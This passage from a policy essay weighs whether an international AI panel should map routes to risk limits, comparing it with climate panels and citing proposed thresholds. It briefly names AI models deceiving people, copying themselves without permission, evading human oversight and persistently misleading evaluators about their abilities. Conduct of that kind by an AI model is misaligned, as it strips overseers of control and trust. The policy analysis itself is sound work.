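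The ministers did name two kinds of ability that could pose severe risks. One is giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and the other is evading human oversight, for example when a model deceives people or copies itself without permission. They left out hacking, although it has the best test data. A panel that wanted candidate limits would have to collect them from the EU and California, company frameworks and outside researchers.

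Climate panels began with little more agreement on limits than exists for AI now. The 1992 convention ruled out "dangerous" interference with the climate without giving a number, and governments did not formally adopt a 2°C limit together until Cancun in 2010, nine years after the IPCC had compared stabilisation levels chosen by researchers. So the lack of agreed AI limits is a poor reason not to map pathways. But climate negotiators had a treaty and met every year to argue about the same goal, whereas the plan made in Seoul faded as soon as a host with different priorities took over.

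### How long a map stays valid

Suppose the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months. In a year it doubles three times, so agents that could manage a two-hour task when one annual report came out can manage a sixteen-hour task when the next one does. A report's evidence is older than the report, because authors have to stop collecting it before they publish. If they stop four months before publication, the evidence is sixteen months old by the time the next report replaces it, and agents can complete tasks sixteen times as long.

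Test results in 2026 changed almost as fast. AISI reported the first completed 32-step attack, and only about eight months later it reported Astra's success on the harder network. The example map is also dated, since the longest delay it gives for the strictest limit ended in November.

Some parts of a map go out of date much more slowly than others. Task length measures ability, and Jackson and colleagues stress that ability turns into harm only through attackers, targets and defences, which change at their own pace. A finding such as "to keep a model with this ability away from criminals, developers must protect its files in these ways" may remain true for every later model with the same ability, unless thieves become more skilled. The dates and expected delays go out of date first, along with the list of limits that developers can still keep. A panel could date each entry and name the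 event that would make it obsolete, such as the release of an open-weight model that passes the same test.

The panel could also revise the map whenever the evidence changes. The workshop's participants disagreed on how often to update risk models, but most thought that events should trigger updates in addition to any regular schedule. A much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new test result or the failure of a central assumption would all be reasons to update. The participants wanted modellers to record every assumption, the evidence for it and their confidence in it, so that they could see which assumptions a new event had overturned. Participants also worried that too few people and too little money were available for this. The UN panel has shown that it can work faster than an annual schedule. Its brief on OpenAI's agents came out about two months after the incident ended, although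 describing one incident is much less work than comparing several limits.

Climate panels have not faced this problem to the same degree. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly 4.5% of the 890 billion in the sixth report's scenarios for staying below 2°C, so that part of the map changes slowly. The entry for 1.5°C aged faster, because emissions from 2020 to 2026 used up more than half of its 510 billion tonnes. Modellers responded by drawing new routes, and few people argued that they should give up. But a climate panel can finish a report before its limits are out of reach. An AI panel needs to check whether it can do the same for each limit, because an entry that takes a year to prepare is useless if developers are likely to pass the limit in six months.

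### Someone to act on the map

The US delegation in New Delhi explicitly rejected global governance of AI, IAPS reports. But Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures, because it endorsed the summit's declaration. In either case, a map of AI limits would have no user if only a world authority could use it.

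No world authority can impose a limit on AI, but none has ever been able to impose a temperature limit either. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and the countries that joined the Paris Agreement choose their own targets. The Bali Box still influenced the EU's negotiating position and a Dutch court order. National and regional authorities can act on AI too. The European Commission can change its compute threshold, and the export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

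AI differs from climate in what one government can achieve alone. If the Netherlands cuts its emissions by a tonne, the world's total falls by most of that tonne whatever other countries do, but if one government restricts its own developers' hacking models, the benefit lasts only until an open-weight model from elsewhere catches up. A map's assumptions should therefore include which countries take part. A panel could show how much each limit would help if only the United States adopted it, if the EU joined, and if China did as well. Governments that doubt the value of an agreement would then see how much of the benefit depends on one.

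### The case for informing only

Given the missing links between limits and harm, a panel could decide to report only the evidence. Participants in the workshop doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, and Jackson and colleagues warn that fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy. A table looks authoritative even when half its entries are marked "no estimate". Readers who lose trust in a panel over a premature map may not believe a better one. This reasoning is most persuasive for loss of control, which has no past cases from which to estimate probabilities.

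But developers and legislators keep setting limits while a panel waits, and without a comparison they cannot see what a slightly stricter or looser limit would do. Jackson and colleagues also think that building a model is useful before it produces any numbers, because it forces people to state their assumptions and shows which step of an attack is hardest for the attacker. And the research a panel is waiting for may not be done until someone asks for it, as was the case with the 1.5°C scenarios.

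### The case for naming limits

Raman and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence. They want policies that prevent the worst harms instead of responding afterwards, so they advocate "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is substantially more useful to a malicious user than existing sources such as the internet and scientific papers. For hacking, one of the thresholds is enough expertise to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. For deception, the threshold is the ability to substantially and persistently mislead evaluators about the model's abilities or safety.

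The paper calls for a wide margin of safety. Its authors regard nearly all current safeguards as unreliable, because users can get around them or remove them with further training, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. For models with open weights, they suggest setting the threshold well below the ability of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it. They offer their table as a template for companies and governments, and do not claim to have drawn red lines. They also want regulators and affected communities to help decide which harms are acceptable.

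The events of 2026 give this position some support. OpenAI rated Astra Critical within a month of first doubting that it could safely rule out that level, and no international panel could have compared the options in that time. Rudner's reasoning about drugs and belt buckles also supports acting on weaker evidence if wrongly allowing a catastrophe is far worse than wrongly delaying a product.

But Raman and colleagues do not estimate the burden their thresholds would impose, so readers cannot tell whether the margin is reasonable or excessive. Part of that burden would fall on defenders who need capable models. The paper calls intolerable risks "absolute", meaning that no benefit could justify accepting them. That is hard to dispute once people agree that a risk is intolerable, but their disagreement is usually about which risks are intolerable.

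The hacking threshold also leaves the next decision open. On any ordinary reading, Astra has passed it. Raman and colleagues say that not every threshold calls for an immediate halt and that some should trigger stronger risk management. A government would still have to choose between restricting access, delaying release and banning the model. Although experts had already named the limit, the government would need a map showing what each option would achieve and what its drawbacks would be.

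Independent scholars can name limits, but the UN panel's mandate forbids it from doing so. The two kinds of work can support each other if panels take the scholars' thresholds as candidate limits and compare them with others. Three of the Berkeley authors, Deepika Raman, Nada Madkour and Krystal Jackson, also co-wrote the paper on risk modelling. In it, they and their colleagues describe existing threshold definitions as largely qualitative or based on capability, without the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. They seem to regard naming limits and measuring their consequences as parts of the same job.

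### Smaller maps

A panel that accepts most of these objections can still draw a map if it attempts less. It could shrink the map in several ways:

| Smaller form | What it leaves out | What a reader could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| One danger only | Comparisons with other dangers | Which limit on hacking gains defenders the most time |
| Rankings without amounts | Total harm and total cost | Whether several models agree that one limit prevents more attacks than another |
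| One limit that a government has already set, with several routes to it | Stricter and looser limits | Which combination of safeguards meets the limit with the fewest false alarms |
| Measures and costs only | The harm prevented | What each limit would demand of developers and users |

The last form is the easiest to produce and the most likely to mislead, because it would count against strict limits, as GATE's figures would. A panel should publish it only with a prominent warning, or for limits that a government has already decided to choose between.

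The danger that is easiest to map may not be the one where a limit matters most. On the evidence, hacking is the obvious candidate, because it has public tests and a shared catalogue of attack steps, MITRE ATT&CK, which modellers can reuse. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. But Raman and colleagues suggest drawing a line earlier for biological and chemical weapons, because physical defences are slower and more expensive to build than software patches.

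For biological misuse, a panel could map a single step on the path from a chatbot to an epidemic instead of modelling the whole path. In an uplift study, some novices attempt a harmless stand-in task with an AI model and others with only the internet, and researchers compare how many succeed. Raman and colleagues distinguish between merely detectable, substantial and severe increases, which would give a panel three candidate limits.

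The strictness of a limit also depends on how testers apply it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is a rise of 20 percentage points in the success rate, and a study finds a rise of 12 with an uncertainty range from 2 to 22. Raman and colleagues describe two possible rules. If the average has to be below the limit, the model passes. If the top of the range has to be below it, the model does not pass until someone runs a larger study. Four times as many participants would roughly halve the range, to between 7 and 17 if the average stayed the same, and the model would then pass under both rules. In this case the stricter rule requires more time and a bigger study but does not ban the model. A panel could work out the effect of the stricter rule for each of the three limits without estimating how many terrorists there are.

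Studies like this can also partially check larger risk models. Modellers can predict an uplift study's result in advance, and if they are badly wrong about that one step, nobody should trust their overall risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues call such partial validation underexplored.

Three or four limits, named by governments, are probably enough for a first attempt. The map would need a small permanent team to revise it when new models appear. If the ranking of the limits stayed the same through two or three new models, decision-makers could rely on it for longer than on any single number. If the ranking changed every time, the panel would have good reason to go back to informing until the evidence improved.
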